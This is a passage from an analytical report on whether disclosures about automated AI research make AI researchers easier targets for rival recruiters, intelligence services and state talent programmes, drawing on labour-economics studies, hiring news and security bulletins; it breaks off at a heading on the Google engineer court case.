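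Suppose a researcher divides eight hours equally among four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Output is then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If AI takes over two of the tasks and does them as well as the researcher did, the researcher can spend four hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. Before automation, someone who could do one of the remaining tasks 10% better would have added 1.6 units of output. Afterwards the same advantage adds 6.4, so a rival has more reason to pay for it.

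By the same logic, losing a competent researcher would do more damage than it did when the work was spread across many people. Someone who wanted to slow a developer down would therefore have more to gain by hiring that person away or frightening them.

All of this depends on the AI being unable to do the remaining tasks. *Automation, Partial and Full* finds, in a related model, that demand for human work rises while only some steps of a complex task are automated and declines once machines can do the whole task. Gans adds in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because an employer that might soon do without its workers has a stronger bargaining position.

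Gans also discusses work by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who argue that the effect depends on which tasks disappear. If software removes the routine parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise even as employment falls. If it removes the hardest parts, more people can do the job and expertise becomes less scarce.

Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, so the company had probably not yet reached the turning point. Its most capable research scientists, whose tasks AI was slower to take on, may therefore have been growing more valuable. It is less clear whether its engineers were too. Evidence about pay in other occupations can't settle this, and the models don't predict when the turning point will come.

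### The case that the value is moving into systems

The opposing view is that the valuable knowledge is moving into code, trained models and computing power. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes, which nobody can memorise, and a recruit can't bring a data centre to a new job. The case of the employee who produced a thousand training environments also supports this view, because he used his employer's internal tools. A rival that hired him but lacked those tools might get much less from him.

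The best statistical evidence for it comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), who compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They tried to separate three influences on scores in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning: computing power, progress shared across the industry, and each developer's own methods. For the best models, computing power explained 80–90% of performance. The training compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared technical progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by only 7.5.

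If that still holds, a company with too few chips cannot reach the frontier by hiring a few people. But with smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of each unit of computing power as others. A company short of chips has the most to gain from such efficiency, and might pay a great deal for someone who understands it.

The comparison doesn't measure how much of a developer's advantage its researchers could take with them. Mertens and colleagues count datasets, fine-tuning methods, engineering skill and the use of stronger "teacher" models as parts of the secret sauce, and a departing employee can lawfully take only some of these. Among models from the same developer, efficiency also varied by a factor of 41 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, so even the company that owns a recipe may not be able to apply it consistently.

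Another problem with reading the 80–90% as a measure of how little people matter is that the method explains only differences between models. If every leading developer employs excellent researchers, their skill will account for few of those differences, even though none of the models could exist without them. The data also end in March 2025, before agents took over much of the coding.

A researcher can easily remember that a promising method failed at large scale, or which of two designs worked. Knowing this could save a rival months of expensive experiments. Such knowledge becomes less valuable as methods change, and automated research could speed this up.

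Even if most of the value moves into systems, staff may not be safer. Lawful recruiters would have less reason to pursue researchers, but people with access to the files would become more attractive targets for thieves. Automation could also give each remaining employee wider access if a few people supervise agents that work across many parts of a company.

### What would settle the argument

The most informative evidence would come from people changing jobs. If the value moves with researchers, the new employer's models should perform better for the same amount of computing power, and the old employer's should improve more slowly. If the value is in the systems, the new employer should gain little until it has built similar tools. Labour economists use job moves this way to separate what workers and employers contribute to wages. A clear answer would require many moves, because companies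 that hire prominent researchers often buy more chips at the same time.

A developer could also run a trial in which strong and average researchers do the same work with and without AI agents. If the gap in their performance widened with the agents, that would support the view that automation increases the value of talent. A narrower gap would suggest that the agents had replaced some of the skill. The result could depend on the task, because agents could narrow the gap in coding while widening it in choosing experiments.

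Pay is weaker evidence. Rising salaries for a shrinking number of researchers would fit Gans and Goldfarb's model, but salaries also rise when investors invest heavily in an industry. A later fall in pay wouldn't disprove the model, which predicts that human work can lose value once AI handles the last bottleneck. To interpret the fall, an analyst would need to know whether AI had begun to choose experiments as well as the best researchers do.

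## How rival companies and outside analysts find researchers

Companies that recruit openly leave a fairly good record of how they choose people, because candidates talk to reporters and employers complain when they lose staff. The best-documented case is Meta's 2025 drive to staff a lab for superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans. Meta had no report on automated AI research, so the case shows how much a rich and determined recruiter can do without one.

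### Meta's list

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a model that disappointed users and critics. By June, people across Silicon Valley were talking about "The List" of leading AI researchers and engineers that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spent months compiling. Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg's Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach Has Tech* (2025), a Wall Street Journal story, describes the typical person on it as in their twenties or thirties, with a doctorate from an elite university and experience at a company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

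Zuckerberg spent days reading research papers to look for candidates. Recruiters can also use Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, to see how often other researchers cite someone. In a group chat, Zuckerberg and two Meta executives discussed hundreds of possible recruits and how to approach them, including whether each person preferred email, text messages or WhatsApp. Research papers don't list those preferences, so some of that information probably came from people who knew the candidates.

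Zuckerberg wanted a team of about 50, and Meta made offers to dozens of researchers at OpenAI alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pitch to his staff included a $100 million signing bonus (Paoli, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg has a literal list of AI all-stars to whom he's*). Most people probably got less, and one researcher who accepted wrote on X, "No, we did not get 100M."

Hiring fifty people at the highest price, $100 million each, would have cost Meta $5 billion, about 7% of the roughly $70 billion it planned to invest in AI that year. Meta could therefore afford to make many offers and had little need for a report to narrow its list of candidates.

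Zuckerberg tried to hire several of the field's biggest names, including OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, but money didn't persuade them. After several colleagues left, Chen told staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something" and that OpenAI was adjusting its pay.

### Who joined and who left

At the end of June, Zuckerberg named 11 recruits in a memo to staff. eWeek's *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* counts seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, an AI hardware company. Paoli counts only five from OpenAI, but eWeek's figures add up to 11. Meta also hired three researchers who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office the year before, and it kept hiring after the memo, so 11 is a minimum.

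Within two months of Zuckerberg's announcement, at least eight employees had quit Meta's new division, according to a Business Insider story summarised by TipRanks. Most of them were long-serving Meta staff who had helped build its AI infrastructure, so the count is weak evidence of how many recruits Meta failed to keep. But The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) reports that Meta confirmed one new member of its core team left after a few weeks. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Meta also lost one of its highest-paid recruits in September 2026.

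Meta therefore had more trouble persuading these people to join and stay than finding them, and a report on which teams are productive would not have helped it persuade them.

### Hiring in 2026

Other companies have since recruited in similar ways. In January 2026, OpenAI hired three top executives from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, according to *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026). Anthropic was meanwhile drawing away OpenAI researchers who worked on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended. In one week of June, Google lost a co-leader of its Gemini models to OpenAI and a leader of its AlphaFold protein research to Anthropic, according to *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026). In August, Jeff Dean, who had been at Google since 1999, left to launch a start-up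 with several top researchers. Google's parent company invested in it, according to *Google* (The Week, 2026).

These people were all prominent, so their new employers hardly needed help to notice them. News reports feature such people partly because reporters seldom cover an unknown engineer who changes jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Presumably few of them were famous.

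Developers already compete for people who work on automated AI research. Axios cites a report that a co-founder of Thinking Machines rejoined OpenAI in the summer to work on recursive self-improvement. Axios also found that some researchers expect AI to take over more of their work and weaken their bargaining position, and see a limited time in which to sell their skills. This would make them more willing to listen to offers now, regardless of any report about their team.

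### What DeepSeek's author lists revealed

An outsider can learn a lot about a company's staff without recruiting anyone. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) examined the people behind DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which had surprised the industry. They started with only the author lists of the company's five research papers.

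The papers named 223 people. Zegart and Johnston looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that records the institutions authors give on their papers. They found profiles for 211 and a history of affiliations for 201, and used these to reconstruct each person's moves between institutions and countries. They concluded that 111 people, more than half, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions, and 49, about a quarter, had studied or held a position at a US institution. Of those 49, 31 had been in the United States for just one year.

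The papers also gave clues about which people mattered most. Zegart and Johnston called the 31 people who appeared on all five papers the company's "Key Team". The R1 paper marked 18 of its contributors as core. The V3 report listed research and engineering staff separately from people who labelled data or worked in business and compliance. Without that separation, a reader could have mistaken nearly a quarter of the 197 people listed for technical researchers.

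Some of the career histories look wrong, probably because OpenAlex confused some DeepSeek staff with other people who share their names. Zegart and Johnston list a children's hospital in Boston, a drug company and a health-care provider in Florida as current employers. The histories also show DeepSeek's founder moving between China and the United States several times, although published profiles describe a career spent in China. Such errors would tend to add foreign institutions to the records of people who never left China, so the true share with US experience may well be below a quarter.

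The measures of importance are uncertain too. A person may appear on every paper because of long service rather than importance, and Zegart and Johnston's text and table disagree about which members of the Key Team were core contributors to R1. Their broad conclusion, that China can train most of its own leading researchers, doesn't depend on any single record, but errors would matter much more to a recruiter or spy who acted on one of these histories.

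The method could also be used outside China. Zegart and Johnston also collected citation figures for the 265 people credited on the system card for OpenAI's o1 model. An outsider could use a comparable list to reconstruct the careers of many employees at almost any developer that credits its staff.

### Whether visibility makes researchers move

Meta's recruits were well known and many of them moved, but this doesn't prove they moved because they were well known. Good researchers tend to publish more and get more offers. Economists have tried to separate the effect of visibility from that of ability by comparing similar researchers who differed in what outsiders could see about them.

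Wu (2023), in *Reveal or Conceal?*, listed about 96,000 people with doctorates from leading US computer science departments and found LinkedIn profiles for more than 40,000 of them. Wu then linked their job histories to conference papers and patent applications, and compared people at the same employer in the same year, allowing for education and experience. At companies other than the study's top firms (Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Apple), workers with a new paper were 27% more likely than similar coworkers without one to change employer in the next year.

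Patent applications allowed a sharper test because they normally stay secret for 18 months. Companies file them for about a quarter of the papers their researchers publish, usually the better ones. During those 18 months, anyone can read the paper and see who wrote it, but only the employer knows that it thought the work worth patenting. While the applications were secret, researchers who wrote these papers were less likely to leave than those whose papers had no patent application. Once the applications became public, these researchers were more likely to leave, and 35% more likely to join a top firm.

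Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. They compared people whose papers were accepted with people whose papers were rejected, weighting the two groups to match in referees' scores, job history and other characteristics. ICLR also publishes the papers it rejects, so recruiters could have found people in either group. Acceptance had the largest effect on moves to top firms among students and postdoctoral researchers.

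| Study | What outsiders learned | Comparison group | Added chance of moving to a top firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | The person had written a new paper | Coworkers without a new paper | 1.8 percentage points in the next year |
| Wu | The employer had applied to patent the work | Authors of papers with no patent application | 1.3 percentage points, looking three years ahead |
| Miserocchi and colleagues | ICLR had accepted the person's paper | Authors of similar papers that ICLR rejected | 3 percentage points after one year, 4.5 to 6.7 in the next two |

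These effects are large relative to how rarely people move, but modest in absolute terms. In Wu's data, a new paper raised the yearly chance of joining a top firm from about 3.5% to 5.3%. If the patent result held for a team of eight, it would lead to about 0.1 extra moves across the whole team.

There are other possible explanations. Patented work tends to attract more citations, which build up slowly, so rivals might have recognised its authors later even if the patent office had published nothing. Researchers whose papers are accepted also attend a conference where companies recruit. Miserocchi and colleagues found that acceptance raised students' and postdocs' chance of joining one of the conference's sponsors within three years by 10 percentage points, and some of that increase could come from conversations at the event.

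Both studies also mostly describe an older job market. Their lists of top firms don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, and researchers now receive offers that would have seemed implausible in 2020. The studies can't show whether having an online profile makes someone easier to hire away, because both take job histories from such profiles and leave out anyone without one. They measure papers and patents, so they give no estimate for open-source code.

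### Whether researchers are already easy to find

Influential papers were enough to put a speech-recognition specialist with almost no other online presence on Zuckerberg's recruiting list for Meta. This supports a common objection, that a report can't expose researchers whose names are already public. Outsiders also follow researchers' moves closely. Fried (2026) notes in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that an account on X had already posted about that hire and had been right about a number of others.

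Private networks make the objection stronger, because people with contacts can ask who did the important work. The people on Meta's list generally knew one another. Some had lived in the same group houses in San Francisco, and when Meta called, they compared notes about who else had an offer and sometimes negotiated as a group. The three researchers from Zurich had worked together before they joined OpenAI. Meta's new AI leaders also had connections. Fortune (2025) reported that Nat Friedman, who came to run applied research, was a long-standing investor in the company founded by Alexandr Wang, the head of the new laboratory.

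The Wall Street Journal's account describes names coming from both papers and colleagues but doesn't trace individual candidates to either, so it is hard to tell how many came from each. Colleagues' personal knowledge must have mattered a good deal, though, because author lists are long and citations take years to accumulate. Recruiters also learn from the people they interview. Apple alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

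A researcher's name doesn't show how much that person matters. The Wall Street Journal compares AI researchers with professional athletes, whose performance anyone can look up, and points out that outsiders have no such statistics for research. Profiles are a poor substitute because people write their own. After Llama 4 failed to impress, some Meta researchers who had worked on it removed it from their LinkedIn pages. A developer's figures for each team's productivity would be closer to athletes' statistics, and staff could not edit them.

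Wu's patent result is the best evidence for this reply. The authors' names had been on the papers for many months before the patent applications let outsiders see how their employer valued the work. A report crediting one team with most of a company's gains would reveal the same kind of judgement, but it would be a weaker signal about any individual, since a patent application names its inventors. A patent application also describes the invention, which may itself have interested rivals.

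Papers tell outsiders less over time about researchers who work at large companies. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after researchers moved to top firms, their publication output had fallen by about 57% relative to that of researchers who had taken tenure-track university posts. A current report could give outsiders information about these researchers' work that papers don't provide.

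On balance, the objection is right about famous researchers but not about some of their colleagues. AI recruiters already know who led a major model, and a productivity figure would hardly change that person's prospects. The ICLR results were strongest for people early in their careers, which suggests that new information matters most for people like a capable junior engineer on an obscure team. Even so, that engineer's colleagues know how good the engineer is, and some of them will eventually work for a rival.

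This comparison applies to companies that recruit openly and employ the candidates' former colleagues. An intelligence service may have fewer people to ask, so the same report could be more useful to it.

### What researchers gain from being visible

For researchers, more visibility usually means better offers. Wu found that workers with new papers or newly public patent applications were also more likely to be promoted, to join companies that pay more, and to become scientists instead of engineers. If only their current employer knows how good they are, it can keep them without matching what rivals would pay. Wu estimated that if patent applications and papers became public at the same time, computer scientists' total innovation would rise by about 5%, because able people would reach the most productive firms sooner. This estimate comes from a labour market model and covers the industry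 as a whole, so an individual company could still lose.

Some people at OpenAI used Meta's offers to negotiate more pay and stayed. A researcher who can easily find another job can also disagree with managers at less risk. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of sought-after researchers at OpenAI and other companies who challenge executives in public and influence company policy. Their fame gives them some protection, and future researchers would have less of it if their roles in important work were kept secret.

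Openness also helps developers hire, so they accept some risk of leaks. The accounting professor Yi Cao and colleagues found that highly competitive companies are more likely to publish specific job requirements, even though these may give away trade secrets (George Mason University, 2024). But Axios points out that frequent departures interrupt projects, unsettle the remaining staff, and force companies to pay repeatedly for the same small group of people.

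If a report gave figures for each team, researchers could use their team's high figure to ask for more money, even if they had contributed little. A low figure might make it harder for even able researchers on the team to get another job.

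## How intelligence services and talent programmes choose people to approach

Intelligence officers work more slowly than Meta's recruiters did, often studying a person for months before asking for anything secret. State-backed talent programmes are more like ordinary employers, though US prosecutors have charged some participants with stealing secrets.

### The steps of covert recruitment

Security officials commonly divide covert recruitment into four steps: spotting, assessing, developing and recruiting. ClearanceJobs' *Russia Spies Recruit American Assets* (2017) applies these terms to Russian intelligence officers in the United States who worked under commercial cover, meaning they also held ordinary business jobs. One worked for a Russian bank.

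Spotting means noticing someone who might be useful, and public information about a person's work matters most at this step. An officer can learn from a conference programme or a credits page that someone works on a subject of interest, and a report that singled out a productive team could show the officer which subject to look into. According to ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026), Soviet officers looked for people with useful access or future potential, and access often mattered more than a job title. A team's productivity figure might draw attention to junior staff with that kind of potential.

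To assess someone, an officer works out their access, motives and likely reaction to an approach. Publications seldom reveal much about these, so the officer has to learn about them from social media, from acquaintances or by watching the person. In November 2026, US prosecutors charged a Russian man with spying for Russia on employees of the software and defence company Palantir. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) reports that the FBI recovered a notebook containing ten employees' addresses and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses. If the charges are true, Russia paid someone to collect details that would not appear in a company report.

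Developing means building a relationship, for example through lunches or small paid jobs. A person's published work gives the officer an easy subject for the first conversation. Recruiting is the request itself, and public information hardly matters by then. The US Department of the Interior's *Elicitation Recruitment Brochure* describes approaches as the result of detailed planning, and adds that the person probably knows something is wrong by the time the request comes.

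*Clearance Holders*, a guide for Americans with access to government secrets, describes the process as narrowing a large number of contacts to one or two people who may be susceptible. A better list of names can help recruiters start with more useful people, but it can't make any of them willing to cooperate.

The Interior Department's brochure says that a number of Americans began spying on their own initiative, and a published report would have played no part in a foreign service's choice of them. A service may also not need to recruit anyone. *Foreign Collection Methods*, a US guide to suspicious contacts, lists recruitment alongside simple requests for information, visits, job applications and suspicious network activity. These methods together account for over 80% of cases.

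### The Five Eyes bulletin

On 3 June 2026, the FBI and the domestic security services of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued a joint warning called *Safeguarding Our Secrets*. The five countries share intelligence through a partnership called the Five Eyes. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* describes the warning as the partnership's first joint bulletin of its kind. NZSIS's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* notes, however, that New Zealand had warned publicly about the same activity in 2024.

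In *Safeguarding our secrets*, published by the Government of Canada, the five agencies say that officers of China's military intelligence services, or people working with them, pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms. These fake "cover companies" often look legitimate and claim to be based outside China. They advertise for foreign policy and defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. Recruiters used to contact people directly through LinkedIn, but The Record reports that they now increasingly wait for people to answer the thousands of adverts.

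The recruiters then rank the CVs they receive by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. They hold any interviews online and hide who they are. They may ask about contacts in government or, if the applicant is in the military, about their role and unit. The applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as trade or China's relations with another country. Later the recruiter says the client wants more privileged information and moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. Each report earns between a few hundred and several thousand dollars, with more offered for sensitive material. The money often comes from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

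The agencies list three groups at risk:

- people with security clearances, particularly in defence, foreign affairs and intelligence
- military personnel, including those stationed in the Indo-Pacific
- people with indirect access to government information, such as academics, journalists and think-tank staff

The third group is on the list because an intelligence service can combine unclassified information with more sensitive reporting. According to The Record, the National Protective Security Authority, a part of MI5, calls such people's insights and contacts "pieces of the jigsaw". This is the mosaic theory again, although the agencies don't publish an example of pieces being combined into a full picture.

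A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told The Record that the allegation was "entirely fabricated and constitutes malicious slander". The spokesperson called the Five Eyes the world's largest intelligence network and accused its members of spying around the globe. The agencies say they have identified people who supplied information in this way, and that some faced prosecution or lost their jobs or clearances. The bulletin gives no names or numbers, so readers cannot check this claim from it alone.

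### How far the bulletin applies to AI researchers

The bulletin does not mention AI researchers, and the adverts it describes would attract few of them. It applies more directly to AI companies' policy staff, employees with clearances for defence work, and academics who advise governments. A few hundred dollars would also be unlikely to tempt someone with job offers worth millions, though it might tempt a graduate student or a contractor. Paid consulting is common in the industry, so the first request might not seem odd.

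When recruiters use job adverts, applicants identify themselves and supply a CV that contains far more than any report on automated research would. A report could still help a recruiter rank the CVs. If it credited one team with most of a developer's gains, an applicant who mentioned working on that team would probably move up the list. A report on which grades of staff could use an unreleased model would probably help in the same way.

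The Canadian page also includes a broader warning from Canada's own intelligence service, which says that foreign services try to recruit people in government, the private sector and academia, along with their friends and families. According to this warning, a foreign service's helpers choose and research targets before anyone contacts them. Public information about a researcher's work would therefore matter from the start.

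After the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published *China Targets*, an investigation into how China pursues its critics abroad, two supposed consultancies contacted its reporters. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes both. One claimed to be in Singapore and offered $300 for articles plus bonuses, but the sender's WhatsApp account showed a Hong Kong number and a different name. The other claimed to be in New York and wanted advice on China's treatment of its critics, the subject the reporters had just written about. It later sent a link resembling those that state-backed hackers had used against other targets.

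The timing suggests that the published work led to the approaches, but ICIJ has not proved who sent them. The reporters had also put their names on a prominent investigation, which would attract more attention than a productivity figure for an unnamed team.

Accounts from inside AI companies are recent and mostly anonymous. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that a woman at a New York gym approached an engineer from Google's AI division. She claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her and later heard that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper. If she was a spy, someone had probably looked into his childhood and travel as well as his job.

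### Approaches by other states

China gets the most attention in these warnings, but many states recruit spies. *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson, 2017) puts the number of foreign intelligence services that target the United States at more than 140, although its source is a 2007 speech. The New York Times investigation found that AI companies face threats from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors as well as China. Western governments recruit spies too. In 2025, the CIA released videos in Mandarin that encouraged Chinese officials to contact it. Like the job adverts, the videos left it to interested people to come forward.

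A state can also try to place its own people inside a company. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted the company and would probably continue to. US officials have linked many such schemes in the technology industry to North Korea, whose workers are often after the salary as much as confidential information. Someone planning this needs to know which jobs are open, so the company's careers page would be much more useful to them than a list of productive teams.

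Anthropic also told investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff. Companies list possible risks in investor filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is weaker evidence than the statement about false identities, which describes something that had already happened.

### What official warnings can show

Intelligence agencies' warnings are reasonable evidence that a method exists, because the agencies see evidence that outsiders don't and have good reason to describe methods accurately if they want people to recognise them. The warnings are much less useful for estimating how likely an AI researcher is to encounter a method, because the agencies rarely publish how many people were approached or how many of them disclosed anything.

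Several warnings may also rest on one judgement. The Interior Department's statement that approaches follow detailed planning repeats, almost word for word, a US presidential directive that the Federation of American Scientists hosts online. One was copied from the other, or both from a third document, so together they are hardly better evidence than either alone.

The published figures are difficult to interpret, and they cover much more than AI. The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at defence contractors and at universities with clearances, identified about 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology in the 2025 financial year. According to IANS, this was up from more than 2,700 in the agency's previous report, while the number of suspicious contacts these organisations reported fell from about 32,000 to 22,000. If each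 attempt came from one report, the share of reports that the agency counted as attempts rose from about 8% to 13%. Foreign services may have become more active, but staff may also have stopped reporting harmless contacts.

A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps, which use the prospect of romance or sex, had nearly doubled in a year. The estimate gives no starting number, so this could mean a rise from three to six or from 100 to 200. It could be too high, because staff who have recently heard a warning are more likely to suspect a stranger, or too low, because successful recruitment is the least likely to be noticed. A count of confirmed approaches per 1,000 employees, collected the same way each year, would be more informative than another description of methods.

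### Talent-recruitment programmes

China's best-known talent programme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 to recruit leading scientists to work with China. According to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*, it offered generous packages, and employers had to find jobs for foreign recruits' spouses or pay the spouses an equivalent local salary. China stopped promoting the plan in about 2018, during US investigations of scientists, and quietly revived it two years later under another name. A Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2023) identified the main replacement as Qiming, drawing on more than 500 government documents and three people with knowledge of the matter. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees Qiming, which typically offers signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000 and help with buying a home.

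*Chinese Talent Program Tracker*, from Georgetown's CSET, lists 43 national programmes and refers to more than 200 run by provinces, cities and other bodies. Only some require Chinese citizenship. Strider's *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a proposed "New Thousand Talents Program" in Beijing to recruit 1,000 top scientists, mainly from the United States and Europe. Strider sells security services to companies worried about this kind of recruitment, so its account needs some caution. The proposed programme may also never recruit 1,000 people.

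Programmes find many candidates by ordinary means, such as advertisements and contacts abroad. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that self-described recruiters have advertised Qiming on LinkedIn and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. In 2020, Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute identified about 600 overseas recruitment stations, many run by local professional or community associations. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Overseas Talent Recruitment* includes rules for a scholarship under which the Chinese government pays PhD students abroad up to $16,000 for a year, keeps track of them and helps them return to China after their degrees.

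There is less public evidence that officials search publication databases for candidates, though tools for doing so exist. AMiner, which computer scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing launched in 2006, builds profiles of researchers from their papers and ranks experts on a chosen subject. An official could use it to list AI researchers in an afternoon, but its existence doesn't show how often talent programmes rely on it.

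In 2019, investigators for a US Senate subcommittee published terms from several contracts under China's Thousand Talents programme. Some required secrecy, gave the Chinese institution ownership of inventions made during the contract, or prevented recruits from leaving without permission. Secrecy and ownership clauses are also common in ordinary jobs. They cause trouble mainly when a recruit keeps a job or grant in another country and owes that employer or funder the same inventions or full disclosure.

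Joining a talent programme is often lawful, but a participant may break the law by hiding the connection in a US grant application or by taking an employer's secrets. A Google engineer who had applied to a talent programme in Shanghai broke the law by taking Google's secrets. Since 2022, US law has barred people in programmes it classes as "malign" from federal research funding. One sign of a malign programme is that it requires participants to hand over intellectual property without authorisation. The ban would largely not apply to an AI company's employee who has no federal grant, although their employment contract might forbid a second job.

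Other governments compete for the same people. In 2025, the European Union announced €500 million to attract researchers, and Canada set aside C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000. These programmes have drawn much less suspicion, partly because US allies run them and partly because they advertise full-time moves with few secrecy terms.

### Who accepted China's offers

The best study of a talent programme's results covers Young Thousand Talents, which offered more than 3,500 researchers, typically under 40, money and benefits to move to China full-time between 2011 and 2017. Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) says that foreigners could apply but that most recruits were born in China and had graduate degrees from abroad.

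Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, compared 399 scientists who accepted offers in the first four intakes with 73 who turned them down. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program* gives their figures for the period before anyone moved:

| | Accepted | Declined |
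|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |

Those who accepted still ranked in the top 15% for productivity among young, research-active scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, while those who declined ranked in the top 10%. The large difference in faculty posts suggests that people accepted mainly when they had less to give up. The programme had already found the stronger candidates and made them offers, but, like Meta, it had difficulty persuading them to accept.

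Shi and colleagues then matched the recruits with scientists who had similar education and early careers but stayed in universities abroad. After moving, the recruits published 27% more than their matches. They also published 2.4 times as many papers as last author, usually the laboratory head's position. When Shi and colleagues adjusted for funding and team size, that ratio fell to 1.4, so much of the gain probably came from money and staff. The comparison can't rule out that the people who expected to gain most were also the most likely to move.

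These were academic scientists, and the recruits' advantage was clearest in chemistry and the life sciences, where research depends on equipment and large teams. For AI researchers, the nearest equivalent is computing power, and American companies have more of it. An engineer at a leading developer would also compare Qiming's signing bonus with what Meta or OpenAI might pay. The programmes probably have most to offer researchers who want to lead their own group, live nearer to their family or escape visa problems.

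### AI researchers who move between the United States and China

Most leading Chinese AI researchers who were in the United States in 2019 stayed. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) took a random sample of papers accepted that year by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and tracked the 100 authors who had Chinese undergraduate degrees and worked or studied at US institutions. According to LinkedIn and personal websites, 87 were still at US institutions six years later, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who moved to Chinese institutions could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%.

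Two of the ten who went to China founded companies, one of them Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, so even a few moves can matter a great deal. The researchers may have left for many reasons, including visa delays, better jobs in China and suspicion in the United States, where several prominent prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Warnings that make employers distrust Chinese researchers in general could push some of those researchers towards the programmes that the warnings are about.

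*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a newer and larger study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covered more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. It found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, whereas the United States had the larger share in 2022. Among researchers of Chinese origin, defined as those who took their first degree in China, the share working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. China's gain therefore came at least partly from researchers who stayed and did not have to be recruited from abroad.

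The study also found 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio compares where people were working in 2025, regardless of when they moved, although IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) presents it as a comparison of moves. China's reported "net loss" of 1,729 researchers seems to be the same kind of count. If 57% of 10,000 authors earned their first degree in China and 31% of those worked elsewhere, about 1,770 people had left, and most of them could have done so years earlier.

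The Hoover Institution has extended its study of DeepSeek's authors to 356 people and seven papers. It found that most of those who had trained in the United States returned to China, and that the length of their stay did not predict whether they returned. Because the sample starts with people who worked for a Chinese company, it is unsurprising that most returned, and the finding is weak evidence of how many Chinese researchers leave the United States in general.

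None of these studies records who approached a researcher before a move, so they can't distinguish people recruited by a talent programme from people who took a better job without being recruited. They may also be out of date. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants in the past two years, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners. Many people in the 2025 sample had chosen where to study or work before these changes.

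## What court cases show about how insiders were chosen

Court cases sometimes show who contacted whom, which studies of job moves rarely do. Prosecutors can get emails, travel records and phone data that outside researchers never see. The best-known AI case, *United States v. Linwei Ding*, concerns a Google engineer who copied more than a thousand confidential files while looking for work in China. It gives little support to the idea that adversaries read about a successful team and then approach its members, but two aerospace cases give more.

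### The Google engineer

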